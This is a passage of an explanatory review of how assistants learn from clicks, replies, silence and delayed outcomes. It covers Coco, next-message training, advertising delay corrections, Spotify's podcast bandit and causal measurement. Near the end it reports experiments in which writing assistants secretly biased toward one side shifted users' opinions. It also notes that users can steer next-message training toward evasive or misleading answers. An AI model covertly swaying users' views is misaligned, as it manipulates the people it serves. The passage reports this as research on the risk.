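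If Coco were trained only on clicks and dismissals, it would learn to stop making offers, because users can't react to an offer that was never made. Suppose Ana ignores six of ten offers to set up her notes, some of them only because she is on the phone. Training treats all six as examples of when to stay quiet. The following week Coco makes fewer offers, so Ana has fewer chances to show that she wanted some of them. She can correct this by asking for help, but Coco is meant largely for people who don't think to ask.

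Shao and colleagues therefore added a backward scan. While the computer is idle, the same model rereads the record of the user's activity and looks for signs that the user would have welcomed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. Its instructions require at least three separate observations as evidence of a missed opportunity, which must involve recurring work, so one typo or failed command doesn't qualify. The model then finds the earliest moment when it could have detected the need, and relabels its decision to stay quiet as a mistake. If Ana copies the attendee list into a blank document after three client meetings, the end of one of those meetings may become an example of when to offer help.

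These labels are guesses. Ana may copy the list by hand because it helps her remember who was there, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the scan finds possible opportunities, not confirmed wishes. They expect later clicks and dismissals to correct the errors. Coco also treats silence inconsistently, counting an ignored pop-up as a refusal even though the scan's prompt includes the instruction "Never infer a preference merely from silence".

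The researchers tested the method on a benchmark with simulated users, built from recordings of 108 long computer tasks. They invented four kinds of user, ranging from one who likes to hand over repetitive work to one who wants help mainly when stuck. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged when each kind would want an offer. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of offers that were wanted) with recall (the share of wanted offers that the assistant made). A false alarm is an offer made when the user wanted none. The results below show each model before adaptation and after the better of Coco's two training methods.

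| Model | F1 before | F1 after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.18 | 0.43 | 9% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4% | 22% |

False alarms rose at least fivefold for two of the models, though Shao and colleagues describe the rise as slight. F1 is also a lenient measure here. The published label counts imply that an assistant offering help at every moment, which users would find unbearable, would score about 0.44, better than two of the three adapted models. Coco did learn something about timing, because on the smaller Qwen model precision rose from 0.42 to 0.48 and overall accuracy from 65% to 78%. But a good part of the gain in F1 may come from offering help more often. With the same model, there was no benefit for the simulated user who mostly wanted to be left to learn and wanted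 help at only 10 of 285 test moments.

The benchmark also does not test how Coco recovers labels for moments when the assistant said nothing. In real use, Coco has to get these labels from the backward scan and the user's requests, but the benchmark's training labels already covered every moment.

The evidence from real use comes from a one-week study in which 10 people ran Coco during their normal work. Shao and colleagues counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was quiet as a missed opportunity. They used these counts to calculate a proxy for F1, which rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. The score was zero for six of the ten people on the first day, but all six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

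They also examined the rules that Coco wrote for one of the researchers. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when the researcher was scrolling through the document to check it. Those rules do seem to reflect better knowledge of the researcher.

The study had no comparison group, though, so the rising score can't separate what Coco learned from what its users learned. The stand-in for F1 is

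2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*),

where *T* is the number of offers with a thumbs-up, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of missed opportunities. Imagine an assistant that never adapts and makes the same 12 offers every day. On Monday a new user likes 2, declines 10 and asks for help 6 times, which gives 4 / 20 = 0.20. By the end of the week the user knows what the assistant is good for, so they like 5 offers, decline 7 and ask for help only twice. The score is now 10 / 19, or 0.53. People might also rate more generously as they get used to a product, stop asking because they have lost interest, or simply have an easier week. Giving half the participants a version of Coco that never adapted would have shown how much of the rise came from adaptation.

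While one participant was learning new material, Coco offered to write quiz questions for her. She used the idea repeatedly, and over the next few days Coco got better at predicting when she would want it. Shao and colleagues present this as a good outcome, and it probably was. But Coco had helped create the habit it learned to predict, and the score counts this the same as discovering a habit she already had.

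### Learning from the user's next message

A written reply can carry much more information than a click. If an assistant summarises Ana's meeting and she answers "shorter, and drop the greeting", she has pointed to the words she didn't want. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train a chat model on such replies without ratings or a separate judge.

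The method relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read one. The model answers a request *x* with a text *y*, and the user replies with a message *o*. The system then adds *o* to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been if it had known what the user was going to say. The advantage of token *i* is

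*A*ᵢ = log [ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *e*ᵢ) / *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *e*ᵢ) ],

where *e*ᵢ stands for the tokens that came before it. If the reply makes a token more probable, the advantage is positive and training reinforces that token. If the reply makes it less probable, training suppresses it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for only YES or NO. As an invented illustration, suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.8 before the objection and 0.1 after it. Its advantage is the natural logarithm of 0.1 / 0.8, or about −2.1. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.6 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.4. Training then discourages the extra words and keeps the answer. GRPO, the method behind LongNAP, would give every token in the reply the same advantage.

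Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, going from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Most of the gains were modest, but they came from data that developers usually throw away. The data also weren't on-policy, because older models had written the answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly cut its AlpacaEval win rate to 18.9%.

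The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that other researchers had made by filtering a much larger archive for signs of feedback and keeping about 3% of it. When trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

The results for personalisation are more striking. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the simulated user was another language model, instructed to comment only on whether each answer suited the user's tastes, and that model also judged the results. Real people give far less feedback, and much of it is about something else.

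The method works fairly well when the user's next message is about something else. If it is an unrelated arithmetic problem, for example, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a change of topic sometimes counted as weak approval. When the user doesn't reply, there is no signal, so they had to leave out about 6,000 conversations. Some of those users may have been satisfied, and others may have given up.

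A relevant reply can mislead too. If Ana reads a good summary and then asks for it in French, a model given her request will assign the English words a lower probability. Training could then penalise those words, although she first wanted the summary in English. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A user who keeps rewarding evasive or misleading answers will get more of them.

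Related methods combine this kind of signal with an ordinary reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gives each reply an overall score and also uses the next message as a hint about which words to change. It treats keeping the hint-based training stable as a central difficulty, and limits how far a single change in probability can push the model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version in which the trainers supply the hint. If Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, they insert a list of the available tools at that point, see how the probabilities change, and train only that step towards the new probabilities. They target the step directly because one bad call among hundreds would barely affect the final reward.

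The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Signal | Delay | What the user's silence counts as | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Pressing Tab to accept an edit | Seconds, with a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours | Unpublished, though the similar training for Continue counts it as rejection | Little evidence about suggestions it has stopped making |
| Composer | Users' responses and the edits the model makes (full reward unpublished) | Up to about an hour, with a new version every five hours | Unpublished | Broken tool calls and needless questions that escaped a negative score |
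| Coco | Clicks, dismissals, requests for help and a backward scan | Seconds for a click, longer for the scan | Rejection | Drift to silence without the scan, and more false alarms after adaptation |
| Next-message learning | Change in each token's probability once the model sees the reply | Until the user writes again | Nothing, because the conversation drops out | No way to tell well-meant feedback from manipulation |

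## How is a late outcome credited to an earlier prediction?

Most of the reactions described so far come quickly, and even Composer's users typically respond within an hour. Much of what a developer would like to know about Ana's document comes later, such as whether she went back to it or still had it on Friday. Until then the log has no record of these outcomes, and the developer has to choose how training treats the missing data.

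Advertising companies faced this problem early, because a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. They call the purchase, or any other action the advertiser wants, a conversion. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, noted that conversions can come up to a month after the advertisement. The companies still wanted to update their models within hours, so they had to train on clicks whose outcomes were not yet known.

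### An action that hasn't happened yet

A waiting window is how long a developer waits before labelling an example. If the action happens within the window, the label is positive. Otherwise it is negative. Some negatives are false because the person acts after the window closes.

Let *p* be the probability that Ana ever writes up a meeting. Among the meetings she does write up, let *F*(*w*) be the share for which she starts within time *w*. The log counts a write-up only if it happens and happens in time, so

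observed rate = *p* × *F*(*w*).

Suppose *p* is 40% and Ana's delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 hours. Then *F*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*w*/2), with *w* in hours. For a 1-hour window, *F*(*w*) is 0.39, so the observed rate is 0.40 × 0.39, or about 16%. A model trained on these labels will predict that Ana writes notes after about 16% of her meetings.

The error is larger for slow actions, so a short window makes training favour quick ones. Suppose Ana sends a follow-up email after 30% of meetings, on average 10 minutes later. A 1-hour window includes nearly all of those emails, so the assistant will rank the email (30%) well above the notes (16%), although the notes are more likely.

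The 16% figure also fits someone who writes notes after 16% of meetings and always starts immediately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *TWICE*, a system for predicting conversions, and point out that short-window labels can't distinguish a rare action from a slow one. To tell them apart, the developer also needs some record of late actions.

A longer window catches more of the actions and makes the absence of an action stronger evidence that none will come. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures this benefit as the fraction of the uncertainty about the final label that the window removes. The table applies this measure to Ana's notes.

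| Waiting window | Delays inside it | Observed rate | Chance that a "no" later becomes a "yes" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 16% | 29% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 25% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 35% | 8% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 39% | 1% | 94% |

Gaikwad proves that, for a family of hard cases, the number of examples a learner needs grows at least in inverse proportion to this fraction. As a rough guide, a 1-hour window would require about four times as many examples as complete labels would.

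Waiting for outcomes leaves the model out of date. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance, because new advertising campaigns appear all the time. Ana's habits presumably change more slowly, so her assistant could wait until the evening, but not for a month.

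### Corrections from advertising

Chapelle treated a missing conversion as undecided. One model estimates *p*, the probability that the person will ever convert, and another estimates how long converters take, assuming exponential delays with rate λ. The probability of seeing nothing by time *t* is then

1 − *p* + *p* · e^(−λ*t*).

The 1 − *p* covers people who never convert, and the remaining term covers people who convert after *t*. Training adjusts both models together to maximize the probability of the whole record. Ten minutes after Ana's meeting, the expression equals 0.97. Silence is almost certain then whatever she intends, so the models learn little from it. After eight hours it equals 0.61, close to the 0.60 probability that she never writes the notes, so silence counts almost as much as a definite "no". After training, the developer keeps the model of *p* and discards the model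 of delays.

Ktena and colleagues wanted something cheaper to run. Their system labels every advertisement as unclicked the moment it appears and trains on it immediately. If the user clicks later, the system adds the same example again with a positive label. For 100 of Ana's meetings, this would produce 100 negatives and 40 positives. The positive share is 40 / 140, or 29%, which is too low, but the error has a known form. If *b* is the share of positives in this stream, the true rate is

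*p* = *b* / (1 − *b*),

and 0.286 / 0.714 gives back 40%. The alternative is to correct the training itself with importance weights, which make some examples count more than others so that a skewed sample behaves like a fair one. Ktena and colleagues multiply each positive by 1 + *p* and each negative by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's current estimate of *p*. In Ana's case the weights are 1.4 and 0.84. The 40 positives then count as 56 and the 100 negatives as 84, so positives again make up 40% of the total.

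Each of these methods ran live for a week on 1% of Twitter's traffic. Both corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by about 55% and the click rate by about 23%, compared with a model that treated every early negative as final. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, which would limit the gain in normal use, but the false negatives had clearly been reducing revenue and clicks by a lot.

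Twitter's method adds moments that lead to a click to the data twice and all others only once. If Ana mostly writes up client meetings, client meetings will be overrepresented. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, fixed this at Alibaba by also adding each negative a second time, once it was too late for a conversion to count. Ana's 60 meetings without notes would be added again, so every meeting would appear twice. The paper reports that conversion rates rose by more than 6% in several parts of Alibaba's advertising system.

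Estimates of the delays can also be wrong. Suppose Ana had twenty meetings last week and only five this week. Most of the notes she writes this week may belong to last week's meetings, so her delays will look longer than they usually are. Li and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many conversions to expect from clicks of each age. In an eight-day test on 10% of traffic at the video platform Kwai, conversions rose by about 2% compared with the existing model, which already corrected for delay. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions moved from 0.96 to 0.99. Once a company has made some correction for delay, the remaining gains seem to be much smaller than Twitter's.

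Some outcomes can also be reversed. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied purchases on the shopping app Taobao that customers later returned for a refund. Counting outcomes too early misses some purchases, which lowers the estimate of lasting purchases, but it also misses some refunds, which raises it. Luo and colleagues therefore predict the purchase and refund rates separately, then multiply the purchase rate by one minus the refund rate. In their comparison, this two-part model overestimated lasting purchases by 4%, while a model that predicted them directly overestimated them by 24%. The same problem arises when a user accepts an assistant's suggestion and later undoes it. If Ana accepts 60% of the documents an assistant offers and eventually deletes a quarter of the ones she accepted, the lasting rate is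 45%, but it may look like 60% on the first afternoon.

All of these companies had millions of examples for estimating delays and weights, but data can run short even in advertising. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a study of sparse conversion data, notes that one way of estimating such weights would have almost no usable examples in datasets where every conversion came within a day. An assistant that learned only from Ana would have even less data, and would probably have to estimate typical delays from other users' data.

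### Many suggestions before one outcome

The corrections above assume that the developer knows which prediction an action belongs to. Suppose instead that the assistant opens Ana's document on Monday, makes 40 more suggestions during the week, and on Friday receives a reward of 1 because the document is in use. The developer then needs a way to divide that reward among the 41 outputs.

The standard answer in reinforcement learning is discounting. The training process multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between the output and the reward. The total credited to the output at step *t* is

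*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward received at step *t*. With γ = 0.95, Monday's document earns 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, from Friday's reward. A suggestion made just before the check, perhaps to mute a notification, earns the full 1. Discounting measures how recent an output is, which is a poor guide to whether it mattered.

Averaging over many weeks can partly separate suggestions that help from those that merely come before a good outcome. The suggestion to mute a notification will come before both good and bad Fridays, so its average reward will be no better than usual. The suggestion to open the document will have a higher average if opening it helps. But the number of weeks needed grows with the number of other events in between. Suppose opening the document adds half a point to the week's total reward, and each other event independently adds or subtracts one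 point at random. With *n* such events, the total has a standard deviation of √*n*, so measuring the average to within a quarter of a point (one standard error) takes 16*n* weeks. That is 64 weeks for 4 other events, and 1,600 weeks, or about 30 years, for 100.

Discounting is attractive largely because it limits this noise. At γ = 0.95, the random events add a standard deviation of at most about 3.2 points, however many there are. But training then nearly ignores anything that happens as late as Friday.

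Another way to reduce the noise is to use a learned value estimate, a model that predicts the eventual reward from the current situation. Each event gets credit for how much the prediction changes. The numbers below are invented and don't include discounting.

| Event | Estimated chance that the document is in use on Friday | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting ends | 0.40 | |
| The assistant opens the document | 0.50 | +0.10 |
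| Ana types two lines | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| A phone call interrupts her | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Friday's check finds it in use | 1.00 | +0.45 |

The credits add up to 0.60, the difference between the outcome and the first estimate. The assistant gets its 0.10 on Monday, and later events in the week add no noise to it.

How well this works depends on the quality of the estimate, which is based on past weeks. If the assistant tended to open documents when Ana was about to write notes anyway, the estimate may jump when a document opens, even though opening it makes no difference. Someone also has to have waited for the outcomes on which the estimate is based.

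The two lines Ana typed are an intermediate signal, meaning something observable before the final outcome that helps predict it. If a developer rewarded the assistant whenever she typed in the document, feedback would come quickly, but the assistant would learn to produce documents that people start and abandon.

### Learning before the outcome is known

Researchers at the audio company Spotify looked for a way to use early signals without treating them as the goal. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would return to over two months. They count the days on which a person listens to a show during the 60 days that start when the person discovers it. This count isn't available for a new show until the show is two months old.

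This is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result only for the option it chose.

1. It starts with older shows whose 60 days are complete. Each listener has a record of 60 ones and zeros, one for each day. From these the researchers calculate the average pattern, how much shows differ from it, and how strongly each day's listening predicts every other day's.
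2. This gives a starting belief about any new show, in the form of an expected listening rate for each of the 60 days and a measure of how uncertain those rates are.
3. Each day, more of the new show's listeners' records become available. A Bayesian filter, a rule for updating a belief as evidence comes in, combines them with the current belief. If many listeners return on day 3, the filter also raises the expected rate for day 40, by an amount that depends on how closely those days went together for older shows.
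4. To make a recommendation, the algorithm draws one plausible 60-day pattern for each show from its current belief, adds up the days and picks the show with the highest total. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain shows an occasional chance.
5. The next day's records come in, and the algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4.

The filter weights old and new evidence by how reliable each is. In a simplified version with one number, suppose past shows averaged 10 listening days, with a standard deviation of 3, and a new show's first week suggests 16, with an error of 3. The two are equally reliable, so the new belief is 13, halfway between them. If more listeners reduce the error to 1.5, the first-week estimate gets four times the weight of the past average, and the belief moves to 14.8.

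Zhang and colleagues also prove that early signals can lower the upper bound on regret, the gap between the reward from the best show and the reward from the show recommended. Apart from a small rounding error, their bound is the one for an algorithm that waits the full 60 days, multiplied by e^(−*V*), where *V* is the amount of information the partial records contain about the final reward. If the partial records contain no such information, *V* is zero and the bound is the same as for waiting.

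The researchers tested the filter in simulations that drew on real listening records for 200 shows. They compared it with an algorithm that waited 60 days for each result, one that used a quick proxy (whether the listener came back the next day), and an idealised "oracle" that had all 60 days of data immediately. The filter's regret was only slightly worse than the oracle's. The proxy algorithm kept making mistakes that added to its regret, and the delayed algorithm did about as badly until day 60. When the researchers replaced one of 60 available shows every day, the delayed algorithm never caught up, and the filter had less than half the regret of either the delayed or the proxy algorithm.

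Much of this success depends on step 1. The filter did about as badly as waiting when it started with an uninformative belief instead of the one learned from older shows.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts by the chance that a user would try a show, multiplied by the number of listening days expected if they did. The control version learned the second number only from discoveries at least 60 days old, while the treatment version also used the filter on partial records. For recently released shows, listeners tried nearly 30% more of the recommendations they saw, and listening days per recommendation rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, while slightly fewer recommendations led users to try a show. Neither version used Thompson sampling, so the test provides strong evidence for the filter but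 little evidence about the rest of the algorithm.

A similar filter could help Ana's assistant learn from other users how often a document with two lines on Monday is still in use on Friday, and update its estimate each day. But Spotify can learn about one podcast from thousands of listeners by assuming that people who discover it this week respond much like those who discover it next week. That assumption may not hold for Ana, because her response to the hundredth document may depend on her experience with the first 99.

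### When the user likes something and doesn't react

Some feedback never comes. Ana may be pleased with a summary and close it without saying so. Coco counts an ignored pop-up as a refusal, and next-message learning drops conversations that end without a reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, instead try to estimate what a missing response means.

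Their example is copying text from a chatbot's answer. They write the observed feedback as

*Y* = *Y*\* · *T*,

where *Y*\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and *T* is 1 if the user is someone who would react in this situation. *Y* is 1 only when both are. A silent user may have liked the answer without bothering to copy it, disliked it and declined to copy it, or disliked it in a situation where they wouldn't have copied anything.

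The problem is worse because people react to some kinds of answer more than others. They often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a line of conversation. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and copy 60% of the ones they like. They like 80% of conversational answers but copy only 10% of those. The log would then show that users copied 42% of factual answers and 8% of conversational ones. A reward model (a model that scores outputs for use in training) trained on this log would score factual answers much higher, even though users like conversational answers more often.

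Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate the chance that the user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user would react. When the user is silent, it combines the two estimates to calculate the chance that the user liked the answer anyway. After a conversational answer, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The silence therefore counts as 0.72 / 0.92, or 78%, of a "like". After a factual answer, the same calculation gives 48%. ImplicitRM trains both models on these fractional labels, recalculates the fractions and repeats.

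The researchers tested it on three datasets of answers that people or AI models had already rated. In the training data, they hid every rating except some of the positive ones, as if only some satisfied users had reacted. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
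|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several earlier methods don't treat it that way either. On two of the datasets, some of those methods had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM. The advantage over treating silence as dislike is also larger when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users reacted, and 0.10 when 90% did.

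The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to be safer. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests whether a chatbot resists harmful requests, when the reward model treated silence as dislike. It scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.91 with the best of the earlier methods they tried.

These results come from simulations in which users' silence followed the same formula as the correction. Real users may also copy an answer by mistake or to complain about it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every copy as approval. Their proof that the method is unbiased applies only if the fractions are already correct, which the log alone can't guarantee. An 8% copying rate could mean that 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The two estimates are interchangeable in the equations,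 so swapping them would fit the log equally well. A developer would need outside information, such as a small set of direct ratings, to tell them apart.

Silence and delay can also combine. If Ana likes 80% of the assistant's documents, reacts to half of the ones she likes, and gives 39% of those reactions within the hour, the developer sees a success rate of 16%. The notes she was slow to write had the same rate, but the cause and the remedy are different here.

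### Whether the suggestion made the difference

Even perfect corrections of this kind don't show whether a suggestion caused the outcome. If Ana writes notes after 40% of the meetings for which the assistant opens a document, and would have written them after 30% of those meetings anyway, the assistant deserves credit for a quarter of the notes, but training credits it with all of them.

Advertising companies credit a conversion to a click if it comes within a fixed period after the click, as Gu and colleagues explain. Spotify credits a recommendation with all 60 days of listening if the user clicked on it and began to play the podcast. The recommendation gets no credit if the user saw it and searched for the podcast later. It therefore gets full credit for a user who clicked on it but was about to search for the podcast anyway.

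The live tests at Twitter, Kwai and Spotify measured cause and effect because they compared randomly chosen traffic or users. But each test compared one way of choosing what to show with another. None included a group that saw no advertisements or recommendations, so the tests didn't measure unassisted behaviour.

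## How much do suggestions change what people then do?

To measure a suggestion's effect, a developer has to compare times when the assistant made the suggestion with similar times when it didn't. Suppose Ana's assistant opens the notes document after a randomly chosen half of her meetings. She writes up 50% of meetings when the assistant opens the document and 30% when it doesn't. Because the meetings were chosen at random, the 20-point difference estimates the average effect of opening the document.

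That average can hide very different reactions. For any meeting, there are four possible combinations of what Ana would do with the document and without it. *Unit Selection* (Li and Pearl, 2022) uses the following names for people who respond in these ways, but they work equally well for moments in one person's week.

| Type | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Writes notes | Writes notes |
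| Complier | Doesn't write notes | Writes notes |
| Never-taker | Doesn't write notes | Doesn't write notes |
| Defier | Writes notes | Doesn't write notes |

A defier meeting might be one where Ana was about to start her notes, but the window irritated her and she turned to her email. If *A*, *C* and *D* are the shares of always-taker, complier and defier meetings, then

*A* + *C* = 50% and *A* + *D* = 30%, so *C* − *D* = 20%.

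If the document never deters her from writing up a meeting, *D* is zero, *A* is 30% and *C* is 20%. Out of 100 meetings with the document, she writes up 50, and she would have written up 30 of those anyway. So the suggestion didn't cause 60% of the apparent successes.

The 60% is a maximum. If the document puts her off after 10% of meetings, *A* falls to 20% and *C* rises to 30%, so only 40% of the successes would have happened anyway. Li and Pearl note that an A/B test measures only the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. In one of their invented examples, a vaccine raises the share of people who escape infection from 30% to 70%, even though it harms a quarter of the group.

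Defiers may be rare in practice. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed, so agreement almost never led anyone to abandon an answer. But a second opinion on faces is less intrusive than a window that opens on its own, so Ana's assistant might put her off more often.

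Even if there are no defiers, nobody can tell which of Ana's 50 write-ups the document caused. *Counting Defiers* (2024) explains that someone in an experiment who acts after the intervention could be a complier or an always-taker, and the two look the same. A developer can estimate the share of each over many meetings, but can't tell whether the document caused any particular success. This is a problem for training, which usually assigns rewards to individual outputs.

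A reward for matching what Ana does gives full credit for all 50 write-ups, so it can favour the wrong suggestion. Suppose she clears her email after 60% of meetings unassisted and after 65% when the assistant brings her inbox to the front. The email suggestion earns more reward than the notes suggestion, 65% against 50%, although it raises her rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for notes. A user model fitted only to the meetings with the document would also estimate her note-writing rate at 50%, when her unassisted rate is 30%.

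### A keyboard that looked more accurate when people could see it

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) measured this kind of error directly. The researchers asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model's confidence passed a threshold, which was set so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

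They called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter. They could calculate this for every caption, including those whose writers saw no suggestions.

| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visible | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 55% |
| Visible when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 57% |
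| Always visible | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 61% |

The same model made all the predictions and learned nothing about the writers, yet the share of words it predicted rose by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 8) when people could always see its suggestions. A developer who tested it only on captions written with suggestions would overestimate how well it predicts unassisted writing.

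Most of the increase came from people leaving out unpredictable words. Captions written with constant suggestions had 1.1 fewer of them (0.7 to 1.6). These captions also had 0.4 more predictable words, but that difference could be due to chance. A later, exploratory analysis suggested that many of the missing words were adjectives, especially colours.

Arnold and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Someone about to type "green tennis court" sees the suggestion "tennis", taps it and never writes "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered at least one such shortcut, though the researchers don't know how often people took these shortcuts when they were offered. The same thing could happen with actions. If Ana usually checks her to-do list between writing notes and opening her email, an assistant that offers the inbox as soon as she finishes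 her notes may lead her to skip the list, which would make her behaviour easier to predict.

Hiding the less confident suggestions only partly solved the problem, since captions still had about 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than those written without suggestions. This matters for assistants such as LookOut and Cursor Tab that show only the predictions most likely to be right.

The suggestions also helped people type faster on average, though the fastest typists gained little. People strongly preferred having suggestions. Of the 124 captions with typing errors, 73 were written without them. The researchers didn't rate the captions' quality, so leaving out an adjective may or may not have made a caption worse.

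The effect might be smaller on a commercial keyboard. The keyboard in Arnold and colleagues' study had no automatic correction and made editing awkward, and the researchers encouraged 48 people who had ignored the suggestions in a practice round to try using them. The researchers don't claim that commercial keyboards change writing as much.

### Influence on people who accept nothing

In the caption experiment, people could change their wording by tapping a suggestion, and a log would record the tap. Later experiments found that suggestions can influence people even when they don't tap them.

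In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

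The keystroke logs can't easily explain this. About one in four people with an assistant accepted no suggestions, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Those who finished quickly wrote posts closer to the assistant's position, which would fit with suggestions mattering most to people who haven't thought much about what to say. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so these people may have finished quickly because they were influenced.

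Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026). The study consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in total, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, another had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

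Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, but gives no separate figure for them. They were probably less sympathetic to its position than average from the start, since Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people who each wrote, weeks later, about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and those without one did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman,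 one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The study measured only short-term effects and wasn't designed to identify why the shift happened.

An acceptance log can't capture this kind of influence because it records only whether a suggestion was accepted. If someone rejects a suggestion but then writes something closer to it than they otherwise would have, the log makes it look as if the suggestion had no influence. Suppose Ana closes the notes document as soon as it opens, but seeing it reminds her that she owes a client a summary, and ten minutes later she starts writing one on a blank page. The acceptance log would show a rejection, and a log of predictions compared with behaviour would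 show a correct prediction that seems independent of the suggestion because she rejected it. Neither log would show that the suggestion prompted her to write.

Developers therefore can't treat what people do after rejecting a suggestion as unassisted behaviour. To detect this kind of influence, they need a comparison with people who saw no suggestion, or with moments when none was shown.

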